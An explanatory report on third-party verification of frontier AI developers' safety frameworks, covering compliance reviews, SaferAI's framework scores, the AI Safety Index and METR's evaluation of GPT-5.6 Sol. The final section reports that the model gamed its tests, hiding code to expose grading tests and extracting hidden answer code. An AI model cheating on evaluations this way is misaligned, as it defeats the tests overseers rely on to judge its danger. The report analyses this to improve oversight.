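# Third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety practices

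## Safety frameworks and the outsiders who check them

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. Many have published a safety framework, which is a set of rules the company writes for itself on how it will find, judge and reduce severe risks from its models, such as help with a biological weapon, large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control over the system. Outsiders have little means of telling whether a company follows these rules, because the evidence is inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that board members, senior managers and employees on other projects may not know either. Outside evaluators, which are bodies independent of the developer that test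 its models or examine its practices, have begun to do some of this checking.

### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023 and has tracked them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. Companies run tests to find out whether a model is near a threshold. In seven frameworks, the company also commits to drawing out the model's full ability, because a test that failed to do so would underestimate the danger. A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards on its use and tighter security for its weights. These are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief could copy them and run the model without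 safeguards. Nine frameworks give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR quotes (Version 2), ties required safeguards to a model's capabilities. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices (people with only basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans a release.

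A lot depends on what counts as "meaningful" help and when a company has minimised a risk "sufficiently". The whole group of frameworks has this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve of them, finds commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

The first company policy dates from September 2023. In the same year, the British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended "responsible capability scaling", under which a developer sets risk thresholds and commits to specific safeguards in advance. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to follow this approach under the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced in the AGORA policy database, 2024). Each company promised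 to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to name thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

Four more companies signed later. Six of the original sixteen (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) do not appear on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks. Legislators have since begun to make the commitment a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

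### Three questions for an outsider

Under the last of the Seoul commitments, each company is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. Homewood and colleagues call a review of whether the framework is good enough an adequacy review, and a review of whether the company follows it a compliance review.

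A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A company whose framework contained only the biological threshold described above could run every test on schedule, install every safeguard and pass a compliance review, while its model became expert at breaking into computer networks, which the framework does not cover. Another company might skip a test it had promised and still have a harmless model. Confirming a trivial claim also has little value, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by AVERI, an institute that works to establish independent audits of AI companies. For example, if a developer says only that it thought about safety before releasing a model, the claim may well be true. They therefore want outsiders to hold companies to external standards as well as to the companies' own statements.

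Verification, evaluation and auditing are different kinds of checking. **Verification** means checking whether a specific claim or commitment is true, for example by comparing a developer's published figure for the computing power used in training with the company's logs. **Evaluation** means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, system or organisation, and it doesn't require a prior claim. For example, an evaluator can give a model a set of laboratory problems and report the score. An **audit** is a systematic examination of evidence, including non-public evidence, that ends in a stated conclusion, as when an accountant goes through a firm's books and gives an opinion on its accounts.

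A **compliance review** checks a company against its own safety framework. If the framework calls for tests before each release, the reviewer looks for the test reports and their dates. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" to "audit" because "audit" tends to imply legal obligations, more formal procedure and a higher degree of confidence. The reviewer can work directly from the framework's text, or first break it down into specific, checkable controls and see whether each one exists. The second method takes more work but handles loose wording better. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely. Their evidence comes from research on audits in general, such as the finding that employees perform better when they anticipate one, so the effect on AI developers remains a reasonable guess.

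How much an outsider can establish depends on access, which comes in three depths:

- With black-box access, an evaluator can put questions to a model and read the answers, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access opens some of the internals and records. The evaluator might read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, and notice a danger that the final answer does not show.
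- White-box access opens all of them, including the weights and the training data. An evaluator could then study the activations, the internal signals that pass through the network while it works on a problem.

Even complete access to a model leaves out much of what a compliance review needs, such as board minutes, incident reports and interviews with staff.

Companies have a serious security reason to limit reviewers' access to information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Homewood and colleagues think such an incident is unlikely in a review of an AI developer, and they list precautions that other sensitive industries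 take, including logging every file a reviewer opens and providing supervised rooms for reading documents.

### Risk management and the missing yardstick

To judge whether a framework is good, an outsider needs something to compare it with. Much of the comparison comes from risk management, the discipline that aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have built up over decades, and nonprofits have done a large part of the work of carrying it over to AI. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the nonprofit SaferAI, divide the task into four steps:

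1. Risk identification. The developer collects known risks from the literature, has testers probe the model for unforeseen ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
2. Risk analysis and evaluation. It decides how much risk is acceptable, and sets measurable signs of how much there is.
3. Risk treatment. It applies safeguards to bring the risk down and checks that they work.
4. Risk governance. It settles who answers for each risk, who on the board oversees those decisions, and who has the independence to challenge them.

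*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the process differently. It follows the international standard ISO 31000, puts a planning stage first and treats analysis and evaluation as separate stages, but the content is much the same.

The second step depends on a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk, stated in advance, that a developer must not exceed. Campos and colleagues would ideally express it as probability times severity per unit of time. When they can't quantify severity, they accept a described scenario with a probability attached, such as a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Aviation has a much stricter and better-established figure. The American regulator allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous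 flying by a single aircraft.

To use a risk tolerance in daily work, a developer must turn it into things it can measure. Campos and colleagues use two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as an AI model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the protection, such as how often the safeguards stop a harmful request. A model of how harm could occur links both indicators to the tolerance, so any two of the three determine the third. For example, the tolerance and the AI model's ability determine the minimum level of protection the developer must reach.

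OpenAI's "High" threshold can be seen as a risk indicator. It sets how capable a model must be before safeguards become necessary, but not how much risk is acceptable once they are in place. Campos and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that no AI developer had set an explicit risk tolerance of the kind they describe. Each company's choice of safeguards implied a tolerance, but most outsiders had no way to work out what it was. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation, and ask developers to state their own in the meantime.

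Numerical estimates of AI risk will be rough, because AI has nothing like the airlines' enormous record of flights and accidents. Campos and colleagues would instead rely on structured surveys of experts, who might estimate, for example, which cybersecurity task a model would have to master to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Ziosi and colleagues stress that there is little stable scientific consensus to draw on and that most AI risk standards date from a time when systems were narrower. Still, a stated tolerance backed by a rough estimate lets an outsider examine the developer's argument, which is not possible when the developer offers only the word "sufficiently".

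### Who does the checking, and how far they had got by the end of 2025

Several kinds of organization do this work. Among the nonprofits, METR tests what models can do on their own, Apollo Research focuses on deception, and SecureBio focuses on biological risks. Firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break through models' safeguards. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that these institutes have found problems that developers then fixed. Other groups, such as SaferAI, score the published frameworks. Homewood and colleagues also consider the big accounting firms, consultancies and law firms for compliance reviews, and suggest pairing an accounting firm with a specialist evaluator.

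Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field's specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. The British institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is far larger than METR, which they estimate has between 21 and 50 people.

Their paper also contains the fullest survey of practice as it stood in December 2025. Where published sources ran out, they relied on their own experience. This makes the survey well informed, but several of them work for evaluators that stand to gain if outside checking grows. The survey found that most evaluators had only black-box access, often through the same interface as paying customers. Those who saw a model before release seldom got it more than a few weeks ahead, and sometimes had only days to test it. The pilots with the deepest access gave evaluators some chains of thought, versions of a model with fewer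 safeguards, limited internal documents, private assurances from the company on specific points and, as far as the authors knew, a single staff interview.

The tests were also one-off. Developers kept changing their systems afterwards, often without giving evaluators early access to the new version, so nobody could tell how long a finding stayed true. Confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, determined what evaluators could examine and publish. Evaluators needed the developer's goodwill to see its next model, and some needed its money, which gave them a motive to soften bad news. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers.

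Outside assessors paid the least attention to the developers as organisations. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture, and of little work on how the companies make decisions about risk. Most outside work measured what models could do, which gives only a partial picture of risk because a system may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. Hardly anyone was confirming the companies' specific claims, partly, according to Brundage and colleagues, because those claims were seldom precise enough to confirm. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for grading how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, and place the best existing practice at the lowest level.

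The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, takes a narrower view of the role of outsiders. According to its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes. The Forum describes three uses for them. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work, by repeating a test whose result fell close to a threshold or by checking whether a quiz on pathogens really measures the ability to make a weapon. They can also test the model's safety with their own methods, or provide expertise and extra staff. The report does not cover wider auditing or checks on regulatory compliance.

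Some of the Forum's caution is well founded. Internal teams know their systems best, few outside bodies can do rigorous and secure work, and exact replication is difficult when a model may answer the same question differently each time. Brundage and colleagues do not want auditors to replace internal safety teams, but they disagree with the Forum about the scope of assessments and who controls them. In the Forum's account, the developer decides when and how deeply to engage assessors, based on what it judges most useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria, widen an inquiry in response to what they find, and examine the company as a whole.

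## SaferAI's scores for company safety frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI scores AI companies' safety frameworks on how fully they cover the four risk management steps described above. The graders work from published text, so they don't need the companies' cooperation, but they learn nothing about what the companies do in private.

### From a risk tolerance to a rule someone can test

SaferAI's method depends on the link between a company's risk tolerance and two indicators, a risk indicator for the danger and a control indicator for the strength of the safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues describe this link as an if-then rule in the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. If a model reaches a stated level on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a stated level on the control indicator. If they can't, the company should pause development or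 deployment until they can. The levels should include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

There are three kinds of safeguards. Containment measures, such as encryption and limits on staff access, protect the model's weights from theft. Deployment measures, such as filters on questions and answers, stop customers from misusing the model. Assurance processes provide evidence that a model will not cause harm even though it is capable of it. A company needs them once it can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

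To choose the right levels, the company needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could contribute to a harm. A quantitative risk model attaches a probability to each step. The following example uses a tolerance that Stelling and colleagues give as an illustration, a chance of less than 1% per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The other numbers are invented.

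Suppose that once an AI model passes a certain score on hacking tasks, criminals would use it for 20 serious attacks a year. To succeed, an attacker must break into a network (10% probability), spread through it (20%) and destroy the backups (25%), so each attack has a 0.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5% per year, which is far too high. If the safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, two remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.995², just under 1%. The company can therefore set a rule that when a model passes that score, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of the attacks.

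A verifier could check this calculation by testing the safeguards. If they stop only 70% of attacks, six attacks a year get through and the risk is about 3%, three times what the company said it would accept. The verifier could also challenge the inputs, for example by asking security experts whether 25% is a sensible figure for destroying the backups. It could also question the assumptions that the attacks are independent and that criminals stopped by the safeguards don't switch to another company's model.

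SaferAI has started a project to build quantitative risk models, beginning with AI-enabled cyberattacks. It argues that numerical estimates expose hidden disagreements. Two experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is sufficient because one thinks a disaster is much more likely than the other does, or because they agree that the chance is 5% but disagree about whether that is acceptable. A capability threshold alone does not show which disagreement they have. SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent. Early estimates of accident risk there were poor, but producing the estimates led experts to publish their methods and improve them in response to criticism.

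None of the twelve companies in the study has published probabilities or severities for its risk models. Meta comes closest to describing its scenarios, which include an automated attack on a fully patched corporate network. xAI lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon and restricts its models' help with each.

### How the study grades a framework

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They divided the ideal framework into 65 criteria across four dimensions, with one dimension for each step of risk management. This makes 780 grades across the twelve companies. They publish a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each grade, so companies can dispute their grades.

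Each criterion has a checklist, and each grade is one of seven values. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 10% if it only acknowledges it. Partial treatment with few details gets 25%, a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and a thorough one with minor gaps gets 75%. Comprehensive treatment gets 90%, and exemplary treatment gets 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

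For example, one criterion is how often a company tests its models. Anthropic gets 100% because it ties testing to both fixed time intervals and increases in computing power. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gets 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies get 10% or less.

The authors weight each criterion by how important they think it is, and take weighted averages up to the level of the dimension. The four dimensions then count equally. Anthropic's score for risk identification shows how this works. The dimension has three parts:

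- Known risks (weight 40%). Anthropic gets 50% for covering the risks in the literature and 25% for explaining which ones it leaves out. The two count equally, so the result is 37.5%.
- Unknown risks (weight 20%). Anthropic gets 0%, because its framework contains no process for discovering new kinds of risk.
- Risk modelling (weight 40%). Anthropic gets 25% for using and publishing risk models, about 21% for its method and 50% for outside validation. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the result is about 28.5%.

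The score for the dimension is therefore 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4%, or 26% after rounding. Anthropic's overall score of 34% is the average of this and its scores of 21%, 41% and 49% in the other dimensions.

One judgment call on one criterion can decide which company ranks first. If a grader had given Anthropic 75% instead of 50% for its coverage of known risks, its overall score would have risen by 1.25 points, which is more than its one-point lead over OpenAI. A single such change could not bring the lowest scorer, at 8%, close to the top. To limit the effect of individual judgments, SaferAI had two researchers do the first scoring and two more review every grade for consistency.

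### What the scores show

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
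| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of each | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

These figures come from the study's summary table. The detailed score sheet differs slightly, giving Anthropic 35% overall and putting Meta (30%) ahead of OpenAI (25%) in risk analysis and evaluation. SaferAI also helped G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. The study discloses this involvement, which is relevant to G42's rank.

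The last row describes an imaginary company that has copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion from whichever company has it. This composite would score 51%, almost three times the median. Some company has already written down each of these provisions, so low scores are not just a sign that SaferAI asks for the impossible. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the paper considers leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). One explanation is that the leaders have something to learn from smaller companies. Another, which the paper also mentions, is that a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

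The composite also gives a rough comparison with established risk management. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the framework of Campos and colleagues rather than going through an international standard such as ISO 31000 clause by clause. Judged this way, the frameworks have the most room to improve in governance, where the composite reaches 75% and the median is only 20%. Board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors have a long history in banking and aviation, and an AI company could copy them without new science. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the composite gets only 28%, probably in part because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for AI.

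Risk tolerance is one of the weakest areas. Every company scores below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, and none states its tolerance as probability times severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. All twelve companies score 0% on justifying departures from the norms of other industries. None explains, for example, why it should accept a higher or lower risk than an aircraft manufacturer does.

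Scores are also low for the search for unknown risks, where no company exceeds 10%. Most companies monitor two to four areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have no stated process for noticing a danger outside them. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort to find new categories of risk, but the version the study scored does not. The median score for assurance processes for models that might escape human control is 6%. In this category, the companies mostly describe research they intend to do.

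Several of the lowest grades concern outside evaluators. All twelve companies get 0% on committing not to interfere with what evaluators report, meaning none promises that they can write up their findings independently and without suppression. Only OpenAI and G42 describe having outsiders verify that their safeguards against misuse are strong enough, and both keep this optional. On audits and outside reviews of the company, G42 gets 90% for promising annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic gets 75% for third-party compliance reviews about once a year, but it limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had tested its safeguards on schedule without assessing whether they worked.

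### Why some scores fell between editions

SaferAI has scored companies several times. Between its July 2025 ratings and the later study, Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21% and xAI from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The one-point changes for Anthropic and Meta mean very little, especially since the study's detailed score sheet still lists them at 35% and 22%.

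xAI's decline has a clearer explanation. The company replaced its draft framework of February 2025 with a new version in August. In the draft, it had committed to letting outside testers try to break its safeguards. The new version contains no such commitment, and states only that xAI "may" show vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately also became something the company may do. These changes lowered xAI's grades on outside verification, outside audit and the handling of emergencies.

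Google DeepMind also revised its framework during the study. Its total score stayed at 20%, but the new version is weaker in several ways. It replaces the three named internal councils that oversaw safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It also drops the earlier example of a dangerous acceleration, a doubling of the pace of AI research, and gives no number in its place. A new provision lets Google DeepMind justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies may have good reasons for such changes and may not have changed their internal practice. Without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company revised its framework because it learned something or because it wanted more leeway.

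Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had also dropped earlier, between the first ratings in October 2024 and those of July 2025. A change in SaferAI's method probably accounts for much of that drop, so it is poor evidence that either company became less careful. The first edition used a scale from 0 to 5, left out internal governance and gave credit for anything a company had published, including research papers and model cards, the documents that describe a model and its test results. Later editions count only the safety framework. SaferAI reasons that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once, and that counting everything favours companies that publish a lot. For example, Anthropic published research in 2022 on having testers search for unforeseen harms, but the current method gives it no credit because the practice does not appear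 in its framework.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers more topics than SaferAI's scores but uses a looser method. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (a company's plans for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

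The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results and journalism. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies from A to F. Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

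The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous winter. The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Frameworks, winter 2025 | Frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
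| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | not graded | F |

Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and no company scored higher. xAI's grades fell in four of the six domains, most sharply in governance (from D to F) and information sharing (from C to D). Its grade for current harms remained an F, and the experts criticised it over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale.

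The index's assessment of safety frameworks depends partly on SaferAI, which supplied the indicators and much of the evidence. The experts did their own grading, though, and reviewed newer documents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published new versions of their frameworks in 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings that July. The experts found Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They also found that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that nobody independent had binding authority over the companies' decisions. For example, OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisers, and the experts could not tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release.

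The experts' sharpest criticism was about promises to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop on their own if a model became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One expert judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade for its framework still rose from C+ to B-. The new version's greater detail may have outweighed the lost pledge, or the experts may have disagreed. Outsiders can't tell which, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. SaferAI's method is more rigid, but anyone can trace a score back to the sentence it is based on.

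Almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. One expert wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and another found no formal audit at Google DeepMind. When outsiders test models, the developer often pays them, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, or does not disclose whether they may publish their findings. Only OpenAI told the institute how outside testing relates to its internal use of a model. Some of that testing finished after staff had already been using the model widely for a while, which left a period of risk that outside testing did not cover.

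The two projects sometimes rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the institute places Google DeepMind well ahead. The difference comes mostly from what each project counts. Meta wrote firmer commitments about risk modelling and monitoring its models after release. Google DeepMind publishes more safety research and fuller test results, which raise its score in the index but don't count under SaferAI's current method.

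I also find some of the index's indicators hard to defend as measures of safety. A company gains credit for answering the institute's own survey, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company might refuse to sign it because it disagrees with the policy. These are 2 of 37 indicators, so they can't explain the large gaps between companies.

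### Do the scores reward writing over conduct?

The main objection to such scores is that they measure what a company has written rather than what it does, a limit that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company would score badly if it had excellent internal practice but a framework that lacked detail, and would score well if it had a strong framework that it did not follow. As an example of a company not following its framework, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

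Another weakness is that the criteria reward having a process, even a bad one. A company can get a good grade for defining a clear capability threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It can promise an audit and then choose an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. The institute's index includes some evidence of conduct, such as benchmark results and reported incidents, but its staff could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

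SaferAI replies that a framework should let outsiders see in advance what a company will do. It chose criteria that it thinks a company should document publicly, so a low score is a real failing even if the staff are careful in private. Without a written commitment, new management or pressure from a competitor could end a good practice, and nobody outside would know.

The text of these frameworks also has growing legal weight. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has requirements similar to many of SaferAI's criteria. Penalizing companies for breaking their commitments gives them a reason to commit to less or to use vaguer language. SaferAI's scores encourage firmer commitments by marking down the word "may", but a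 bad grade from a nonprofit is a much milder penalty than a fine.

I think the reply succeeds for low scores and only partly for high ones. When a company gets 0% for stating how strong its safeguards must be, an outsider can conclude that the framework contains no standard to check them against. Better access to the company would not supply one. A high score establishes only that there is something to check. For example, Anthropic's 75% for outside review is based on a commitment to have a third party review its compliance about once a year. Someone still has to find out whether the review took place, what the reviewer saw and whether Anthropic corrected the faults. The 780 published grades are a good starting point for a verifier who has access, because each is tied to the passage where a company made its promise, or to the absence of one.

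## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

A reviewer checking whether a company followed a rule tied to a capability threshold needs a test score they can trust, which can be hard to get. In a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different results from the same set of runs and considered none of them reliable.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon expresses how difficult a task an AI model can complete, using the time a skilled human would need for the same task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR. The calculation has four steps:

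1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For example, converting data files to a new format has a length of 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster has a length of eight hours.
2. The model attempts each task several times, using software that lets it write and run code. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
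3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for any task length.
4. The task length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is. If a model has h = 4 hours and β = 1, its predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Real models are roughly like this. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time.

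The four hours in a four-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the code. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code.

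The method works best when the test contains many tasks that the model fails, because those failures set an upper limit on its ability. By 2026, the test had too few such tasks. The version used for GPT-5.6 Sol has 228 tasks, 31 of which are eight hours or longer. METR (2026) had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the test, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

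Near this ceiling, small choices in the analysis can change the result a lot. In March 2026, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to nine, because a perfect score on short tasks made the curve fall more steeply. Leaving out tasks that are publicly available online lowered the original 12-hour estimate to about seven. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the warning was still there in September.

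### Three results from one set of runs

OpenAI gave METR access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire, along with a setup guide. This grey-box access is more than most outside evaluators had in 2025.

The problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup, although it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect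 how often a model cheats.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model did not do what the task required. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this scoring puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low.

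Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the upper part of the curve. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's engineering ability, because it treats stealing the answer as equivalent to a day or more of engineering. Finding such exploits is also a skill, however, and it matters for cyber risk. The resulting figure is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the test, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

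### A hypothetical 40-hour rule

Suppose a company's framework requires it to install stronger monitoring before using a model in its own research if the model's 50% time horizon exceeds 40 hours. The company tests a model, gets the same results METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol, and goes ahead without the monitoring. The company has complied if cheating runs count as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, but it has broken the rule if those runs are discarded or counted as successes, because either method gives a time horizon above 40 hours. A compliance reviewer with every log from the test could not determine whether the company complied, because the rule doesn't specify how to score cheating.

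The confidence interval creates a similar problem. If the company had to show that the whole interval was below 40 hours, its result would be right at the limit even under METR's standard method. To decide what counts as cheating, METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. A developer that did this itself would be making the judgments that determine its own compliance.

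A better rule would specify in advance how to score the test and how to treat uncertainty. It could require the safeguards if any reasonable scoring method put the model above the threshold. This would sometimes force a company to protect itself against a model that is only good at cheating, but missing a dangerous model could do much more harm than the expense of unneeded safeguards. A threshold of 40 hours would still be a poor choice for this test, because METR trusted its measurements only up to 16 hours.

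### What METR concluded anyway

Although METR had no robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and believed that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of rival models.

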